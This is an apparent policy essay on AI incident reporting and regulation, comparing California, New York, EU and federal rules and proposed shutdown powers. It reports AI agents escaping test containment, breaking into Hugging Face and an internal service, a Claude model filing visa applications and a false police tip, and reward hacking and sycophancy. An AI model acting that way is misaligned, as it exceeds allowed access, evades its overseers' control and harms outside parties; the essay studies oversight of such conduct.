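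The EU's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, even if nobody is injured. That rule fits the break-in much better, but OpenAI wasn't necessarily required to report it. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The Act's definition of a serious incident also doesn't mention cyberattacks, although it includes serious harm to property. OpenAI may have sent the notice because it thought the law required one, or because staying silent seemed riskier.

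New York's shorter deadline alone wouldn't have changed the result in California. The two states define catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, so New York has kept the $1 billion figure too.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic harm from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone wouldn't have covered the break-in, which apparently hurt nobody. More importantly, the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents as a category.

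### The federal position

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to disclose a model's alarming behaviour before it causes concrete harm. But a company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that discovers something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no investor, customer or personal data is affected.

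The White House moved towards a broader reporting duty in October. According to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The order to disclose immediately is hard to follow until officials decide what developers must disclose and to whom.

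A day later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

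The Hugging Face break-in easily meets this definition, as does the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service a week earlier. The visa applications that a Claude model submitted probably do too. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions for the agent. This exclusion makes the category useful to engineers, who need different defences against a hijacked agent and one that crosses a boundary unprompted. But it also means that a company must investigate the cause of an incident before it knows whether it was a control incident.

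The practices are voluntary, and SB 53 is binding but covers very little. In July 2026, no American rule both defined broadly what developers must report and penalized them for failing to report it.

### Deadlines and fines

A short reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. According to Hoefer, the Philadelphia police received a false tip from a Claude model in July 2026, did not hear from Anthropic until early October, and criticised the delay. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company can take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would speed up a report by at most 12 days, while better detection could have let Anthropic alert the Philadelphia police about two months sooner.

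The Hugging Face timeline leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 19–20 July. If the incident had been reportable under the New York, EU and California rules and the clock had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, 25 July and 4 August respectively. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, but an early report would still have told officials who was responsible.

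Under New York's law, the reporting period may start earlier in some cases, because developers must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Since they can't wait until they are certain, they will probably send some reports that turn out to be wrong. This is a reason to let them correct their reports, as California does.

Fines also matter less than they might appear to. Let *C* be what a company expects a report to cost it in lawsuits and lost business, *d* the chance that officials discover an unreported incident, and *F* the fine for not reporting. If the company considers only these costs, it will report when

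*C* < *d* × *F*.

Suppose *d* is 20%. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the company reports only if doing so costs less than $200,000. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, which raises that threshold to $60 million. Real companies also worry that an exposed cover-up would damage their reputation, and most employees don't want to hide a danger. Still, California's fine gives the largest developers little additional reason to report. Raising the fine, making discovery more likely or making reports less costly would help.

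### After the report

A report to California's Office of Emergency Services needs to include only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether the event involved internal use. The office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or other agencies. The law's reporting section doesn't require anyone to find the cause, repair the fault or stop using the model.

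GovAI's brief argues that reporting rules should lead to investigation and repair, and makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
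6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The fourth would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's security staff didn't know that the intruder was their own software. If agents carried an identifier that outsiders could check, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI first. An agent trying to hide might remove its identifier, though, so companies would also need records of what each of their agents had connected to.

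**Preserving data** is urgent because an agent's workspace may exist for only a few hours. The federal agencies recommend single-use computers for agents, so that an agent can't use anything a previous one left behind. Deleting those computers also deletes evidence unless the developer has copied the logs elsewhere. Investigators need the transcripts, the exact version of the model, its instructions and the software around it. Rerunning the test can't reliably replace these records, because a model that chooses words partly at random may act differently the second time.

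Fixing a system can also destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before changing a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Developers can preserve evidence more easily than airlines can, because they can save an exact copy of a faulty model and fix the original immediately.

An investigation should establish both what the model did and why the safeguards failed. Under the EU code, a developer's report includes the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. But the developer writes these reports itself, and GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

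**Correction** may mean changing the model, restricting its use or withdrawing it. OpenAI voluntarily rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, but the state proposed one in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

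Such an order would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it couldn't remove an open-weight model from the machines of people who had downloaded it. Deciding when to allow a restart is also difficult. OpenAI resumed testing in July, and its agents got back onto the internet a day later. The federal practices recommend verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. A regulator could have required OpenAI to show that a new escape attempt would fail, not just that it had closed the known gaps.

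**Sharing lessons** matters because developers build similar agents and test them in similar ways. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own models. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether it helps.

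### Near misses and the example of aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

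The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people can report a mistake without sending it to the agency that might punish them. The regulator also waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

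*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents. Suppose, for example, that agents cross a boundary 100 times a year across the industry, and each crossing has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If companies report only serious harm, officials can expect one report a year. If a single faulty safeguard causes a tenth of the crossings, that report has a 10% chance of involving it. If companies also reported near misses, officials would see about ten examples of the fault a year and could spot it before it hurt anyone.

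The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so NASA can remove a name and still publish a useful account. Few companies train the most powerful models, and a detailed description of an incident will often reveal which one was involved. Pilots also have their own lives at stake. The closest equivalent in AI might be a channel for individual engineers, who may know about a close call that their employer would rather not mention.

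### Safe harbours

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, like a company's own tests, can become evidence against the company. Corporations can't refuse to provide one by invoking the US Constitution's protection against self-incrimination, which covers only people. But they can have lawyers write reports that reveal as little as possible.

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting, *C* in the formula, so the company will report more often at the same fine. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they participated in good faith.

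Overly broad legal protection for companies that report harms would leave victims worse off. If a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting a harm first, it would have little reason to prevent the harm. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs. A company would lose the protection if it lied, reported late or let the same failure recur after promising to fix it. A trial of this rule could follow aviation's example and start with near misses, where there are no victims whose claims the protection might weaken.

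### Too many reports, or too much secrecy

Some critics of near-miss reporting worry that officials would receive too many trivial reports to handle. This could happen if a law doesn't define what counts as one event. A company could count everything that OpenAI's agents did on their message board as one incident or as thousands. One report for each underlying cause, stating how many agents and messages were involved, would be more useful.

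Officials could also require fast reports only for serious events and periodic summaries for the rest. SB 53 already has a version of this. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Adding a count of boundary crossings to these summaries would take little extra work and would give officials a denominator, which incident databases built from news stories lack.

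Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Mandatory rules can then be narrow enough to enforce, while voluntary channels collect unusual events that the rules' definitions don't cover. Voluntary channels are particularly useful for new kinds of failure, which lawmakers can't define in advance.

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and reports that New York's new office passes to other agencies will also be exempt, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Confidentiality encourages developers to be candid and protects security, since a detailed account of how agents escaped could help an attacker copy their methods. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether officials responded sensibly, and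 a government store of such reports would be an attractive target for hackers.

Releasing information in stages would reduce the conflict. Affected companies and other developers could get the technical details immediately, and the public could get them once developers had fixed the weakness. Software companies have disclosed security flaws this way for years. Staged release works less well when the weakness is a tendency of the model itself, such as looking for ways around impossible tasks, because no quick patch exists and the secrecy could last indefinitely.

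### Who investigates?

OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but their findings did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings. GovAI writes that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a company that invites investigators can decide what they see and for how long, and it can decline to invite them next time.

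Government enforcers can demand documents that METR could only request. But they investigate possible violations of the law, and engineers may learn just as much from a failure that broke no law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety, for instance by concealing known weaknesses. Merken and Scarcella add that the Justice Department could use fraud and cybersecurity laws if a company knowingly or recklessly let its AI system commit a crime. State attorneys general can seek penalties under the new state laws, and several have already sued OpenAI over its claims about safety.

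Aviation separates investigating crashes from deciding who is legally responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't fine anyone. People suing over a crash can't use the board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, though they can use the investigators' factual findings. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to the inquiry because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions. An AI equivalent would need the legal power to obtain agents' transcripts, engineers who could read them, and guaranteed funding so that it didn't depend on developers' goodwill.

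In California, one recent law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The governor's proposals would require outside testing from training onwards. But auditors mainly check whether a company follows its rules, and investigating an accident requires different skills.

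Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, and lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed. An engineer who told an evaluator about a worrying test might have to rely on other employment laws or on the company's permission. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, but this helps little if the engineer's complaint is that managers already know and haven't acted.

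Voluntary investigations would be more informative if staff had explicit protection when talking to approved evaluators. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what staff share, since model weights and unreleased research are valuable and sometimes dangerous. The protection could cover information about safety incidents but exclude those secrets, and a government office could settle disputes about what is covered.

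### How much should California ask for now?

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published advice on putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for governments. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to verify what the companies say.

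The advice concerns choices California must make early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. Singer and colleagues also say that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from another think tank, AEI, likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

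GovAI's proposals fit this approach fairly well. Near-miss reports and preserved logs provide evidence without committing California to any particular safety standard. A shutdown power is a bigger step, because officials would have to decide in an emergency whether a model was too dangerous to run, possibly with little more than the developer's first report. That power would be safer if officials also had access to the logs and had staff who could interpret them.

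The current reporting threshold undermines the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. But the officials read the law as not requiring OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, so the summary could list no incidents even if agents had repeatedly escaped from tests and attacked other companies that year.

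## Which safeguards should come before release and which after?

California has chosen to collect evidence first and write stricter rules later. In Congress, however, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 to require government testing of the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. People who disagree about timing mostly disagree about whether it is worse that testing before release misses harms nobody thought to test for, or that a lawsuit afterwards can't bring back someone who has died.

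### Can a rule cover harms that nobody has listed?

AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues against relying on prior assessment. To manage a harm, someone must define it, detect it, and design an instrument to prevent or reduce it. The instrument must also work, raise few false alarms, and cost less than the harm. The essay argues that this process fails at the first step for general-purpose models, because people use them in so many ways that no one can list every harm beforehand. On this view, risk assessment covers, at best, the harms people have already encountered, such as biased output.

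The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues for early action in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, whose title refers to extreme events that few people expected. Kolt reasons that prevention can be much cheaper than repair, that it leaves governments free to choose differently later, and that no payment can make up for some harms. Another reason to act early is that companies can roll out models quickly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

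The two sides are closer than they first appear. The AEI essay accepts that a government may have to stop a release when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Kolt rejects the strict precautionary principle, which puts safety above everything else, because it ignores the benefits people lose when they can't use a technology. But Kolt wants standing rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, while the AEI essay doubts that any routine process can handle risks of unknown probability.

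Emergent misalignment supports the AEI essay, because no list of harms from 2024 would have included it. Invented citations don't support the essay, because they were already well known. The essay also goes too far in suggesting that nobody can detect unknown risks even after release, since OpenAI's automated audit could have found calculator hacking before anyone had named it.

### Two dilemmas

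In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in a passage that Kolt quotes. By the time people can see the need, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a company could easily change how a companion chatbot talks before anyone uses it, but the same change may distress people once millions have grown attached to the chatbot.

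The evidence dilemma is a recent version of Collingridge's dilemma, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues use it to explain California's approach. Collingridge worried that a technology would become fixed before people understood it. Language models pose almost the opposite problem, because they change so quickly that evidence about one model may be out of date when a law based on it takes effect. The law can then be harder to change than the technology. Kolt, for example, considers the EU AI Act's procedure for updating its list of high-risk uses cumbersome.

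Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within a day, but it can never take back weights it has published. The case for checks before release is therefore stronger for an open-weight model than for an equally capable model that its developer can switch off.

### Shavell's four conditions

Liability makes a company pay after a harm, while safety regulation sets requirements beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four factors for choosing between them: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

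Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than officials do. Developers usually know most about how their models behave, but governments may know more about weapons. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department offer classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Such tests could use secrets that a developer's staff may not see.

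Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer could not pay for the harm it caused. The largest harms could bankrupt any developer, and some very small developers, such as a student who publishes a modified open-weight model, may have almost no assets to lose in court.

A developer is likely to escape a lawsuit when victims can't tell which model harmed them, or when each loses too little to sue. Suppose a model's failures cost 100,000 people $1,000 each, and 5% of them sue and win. The developer pays $5 million for $100 million of harm. It would not spend $20 million to prevent the failures, although society would gain $80 million if it did.

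The administrative cost of a rule depends on how many companies it covers. Courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to check careful and careless companies alike. If a safety review costs $200,000, requiring one from each of 5,000 companies that build on language models would cost $1 billion, while requiring one from each of ten leading developers would cost $2 million. Prior review is therefore much easier to justify for the few companies that train the most capable models.

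Shavell concluded that governments should usually combine regulation with liability, and that a company which meets the regulations should not automatically escape liability. Otherwise no company would do more than the regulations require. This partly answers the AEI objection, because a developer could still have to pay for a harm that regulators had not foreseen.

### Matching the instrument to the harm

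| Harm | Predictable before release? | Reversible? | Traceable to a model? | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | Kind and, roughly, rate | Usually | Often, once someone checks | Published error rates, automatic checks, fines for filing |
| Chatbot dependence | Kind, but not rate | Partly | In groups, rarely in one person | Long studies and a duty to act on them |
| Mass fraud | Kind, but not rate | Sometimes, if a bank acts quickly | Rarely | Filters, account bans, duties on banks |
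| Biological attack | Kind, with a very uncertain probability | No | Perhaps, but too late | Testing, restricted access, a power to block release |

False citations need little control before release. Courts already fine lawyers who file invented cases, and every brief identifies the person who signed it. Holding back a model until it stopped inventing cases would deprive everyone of it to prevent an error that a lawyer can find in a minute. People who represent themselves have more trouble checking, so a rule to protect them should apply to legal research products. These could automatically look up every citation and mark those they can't find, which requires no forecast of harm.

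Chatbot dependence takes too long to measure before release. A developer can test for known warning signs, such as replies that discourage users from seeing friends. But if the developer had to prove that a model didn't make people lonelier over three years, the model would be obsolete by the time it was released. Lawsuits mostly concern deaths and other dramatic cases, which leaves out people who slowly become isolated. A regulator could require large chatbot companies to pay for long independent studies and to commit in advance to specific changes, such as shorter sessions for teenagers, if the studies find harm above a stated level.

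**Mass fraud** is a poor fit for developer liability because the victim rarely knows which model wrote the message, if any did. Banks and social networks are often better placed to stop it. Since October 2024, British rules have made banks reimburse most victims of scams that trick customers into sending money, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Victims don't have to identify the software behind the scam, and both banks have a financial reason to stop suspicious payments. Developers should still filter requests and ban fraudsters' accounts, but a fraudster can switch to an open-weight model.

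Early controls are best suited to preventing a biological attack. No developer could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and finding the culprit would not undo it. Estimates of the probability of an attack are too uncertain for insurers to set a premium, but they are high enough to justify testing and restricted access. Kolt recommends combining measures that don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's filters, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the police, and each misses one attacker in ten. If their failures are independent, one attacker in 1,000 gets through. If any attacker who gets past one also gets past the others, one in ten gets through.

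### Staged release

Several safeguards apply both before and after full release. In a staged release, for example, a developer offers a model to a small share of users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 in the first week. A release to 100 million people would harm about 1,000 of them. A release to one million would harm about ten, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing before expanding access. But if the fault harms one user in ten million, the smaller release will probably not produce a single case. It also can't reveal a harm that takes a year to develop.

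A developer can game a staged release by choosing friendly users or setting vague conditions for moving to the next stage. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o went well partly because people like flattery. A regulator could require developers to choose users at random and to write down the conditions for stopping before the trial begins. The main drawback is delay, which can harm people by depriving them of useful medical or security advice from the model.

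Withholding some abilities from most users, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable, works better for rare and severe misuse because it doesn't require waiting for an attack to find out whether the model is dangerous. However, it hinders legitimate researchers and people whose innocent questions trigger the filters.

### Forecasts that trigger duties

Before release, a developer could publish how often it expects a model to misbehave. It would then have to investigate, report or restrict the model if the real rate were much higher. If this duty applied when the real rate was at least double the forecast, it would have applied to two of the five GPT-5.4 behaviours tabulated earlier, calculator hacking and fabricated facts.

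Chance can also trigger the duty. A developer that correctly forecasts one failure per 100,000 replies and then grades 100,000 replies has a 26% chance of seeing at least two failures. If it grades a million, it expects ten failures and has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing 20 or more. The duty should therefore require a large sample, and it works badly for the rarest failures.

The obvious way to game this is to publish a very high forecast. A regulator could discourage that by charging for both high forecasts and overruns. Let *F* be the forecast and *A* the actual rate. The developer pays *a* for each unit of *F*, perhaps towards outside monitoring, and a larger amount *b* for each unit by which *A* exceeds *F*. Raising the forecast by one unit always costs *a*, and it saves *b* only if the actual rate turns out to be higher. The developer's cheapest choice is the forecast at which

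P(*A* > *F*) = *a*/*b*.

If *a* is $10,000 and *b* is $100,000, the developer does best to publish a rate that it thinks it has a 10% chance of exceeding. It gains nothing by exaggerating or downplaying the danger. It could still cheat by choosing a grader that misses bad replies, so an outsider would have to control the grading. The charges should also depend on severity, because using a browser as a calculator is much less serious than encouraging self-harm.

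### Licences, insurance and review dates

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for frontier models, with licensing as one option. A licence could carry conditions, since a risk assessment could lead to unrestricted release, release with safeguards, or no release.

The value of a licence depends on the tests behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods don't yet exist. Until those methods exist, a licence could set conditions that officials can check, such as secure storage of weights, working shutdown controls and preserved logs. Licensing would also delay releases. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, a three-month review of each model would have left the public about one version behind.

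Companies can avoid a licence by staying just below the licensing threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later substantial modifications toward that total, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting one training run into two. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office mentions a power to raise the threshold and none to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, officials could not extend the rules to cover them.

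Compulsory insurance would reward safer developers with lower premiums, but it works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If those losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the clinics use the same model, one bad update could affect them together. The average loss may still be $100 million a year, but it could come from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer would then have to hold far more money or limit its cover.

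In the American nuclear power industry, each operator buys private insurance, the industry shares losses above that amount, and the law caps total liability. A similar scheme for AI would give developers a reason to monitor one another's safety, but the public would bear any loss above the cap, and companies might look for the insurer that scrutinized them least.

Review dates make it easier to correct a bad rule, but the date matters less than what happens if Congress misses it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so opponents could end it by delaying. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for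 three years. If Congress had then done nothing, power would have returned to the states, so companies that disliked state rules would have had a reason to help Congress pass a lasting law.

### Who should be able to block a release?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

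The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures. The bills differ mainly in who acts first.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| When the developer can contest it | Usually gets notice first; hearing and court review follow the order | Before the court decides |
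| How long it lasts | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | As the court orders |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

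Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly, as they can for urgent workplace dangers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and answers that workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the company. Mowshowitz thinks the government should block a dangerous model first and argue afterwards. In his view, the government already did this to Claude Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

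A rough calculation supports acting before harm occurs. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $5 billion and gives the developer time to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A judge who required a catastrophe to be more likely than not would refuse the suspension unless the chance was above 50%.

But if officials suspended models at a 0.5% risk, 199 out of 200 suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary. An administration that disliked a company could also claim a risk of that size for almost any model, and might get its way just by threatening a suspension. FRONTIER limits this danger by keeping orders short and requiring the Secretary to justify the suspension at a hearing. Alternatively, a judge could approve a suspension of a few days on the government's evidence alone, with a full hearing to follow. Either arrangement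 fits irreversible harms better than Anthropic's draft, because a company can usually recover from a short suspension.

The power must also cover models before release. FRONTIER's orders could cover models in development and internal use, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. But officials would have struggled to show in early July that those agents posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

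Evaluators would supply much of the evidence for any order. Kolt favours competition among private auditors, hoping it will lead them to develop better methods. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing could prevent that if officials tested the auditors. Kolt suggests planting faults in AI systems to see whether bounty hunters find them, and officials could test auditors the same way. FRONTIER would also require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether evaluators remained independent of the industry.

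According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft would preserve state liability law, so victims could still seek compensation after a harm. But it would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Cimino has promised to revise the wording on state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has again asked the federal government, in a public letter, to apply his proposed rules to all frontier companies, though *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. If Congress passed the leaked version unchanged, it would have to pass another law to correct a mistake in the safety standards.
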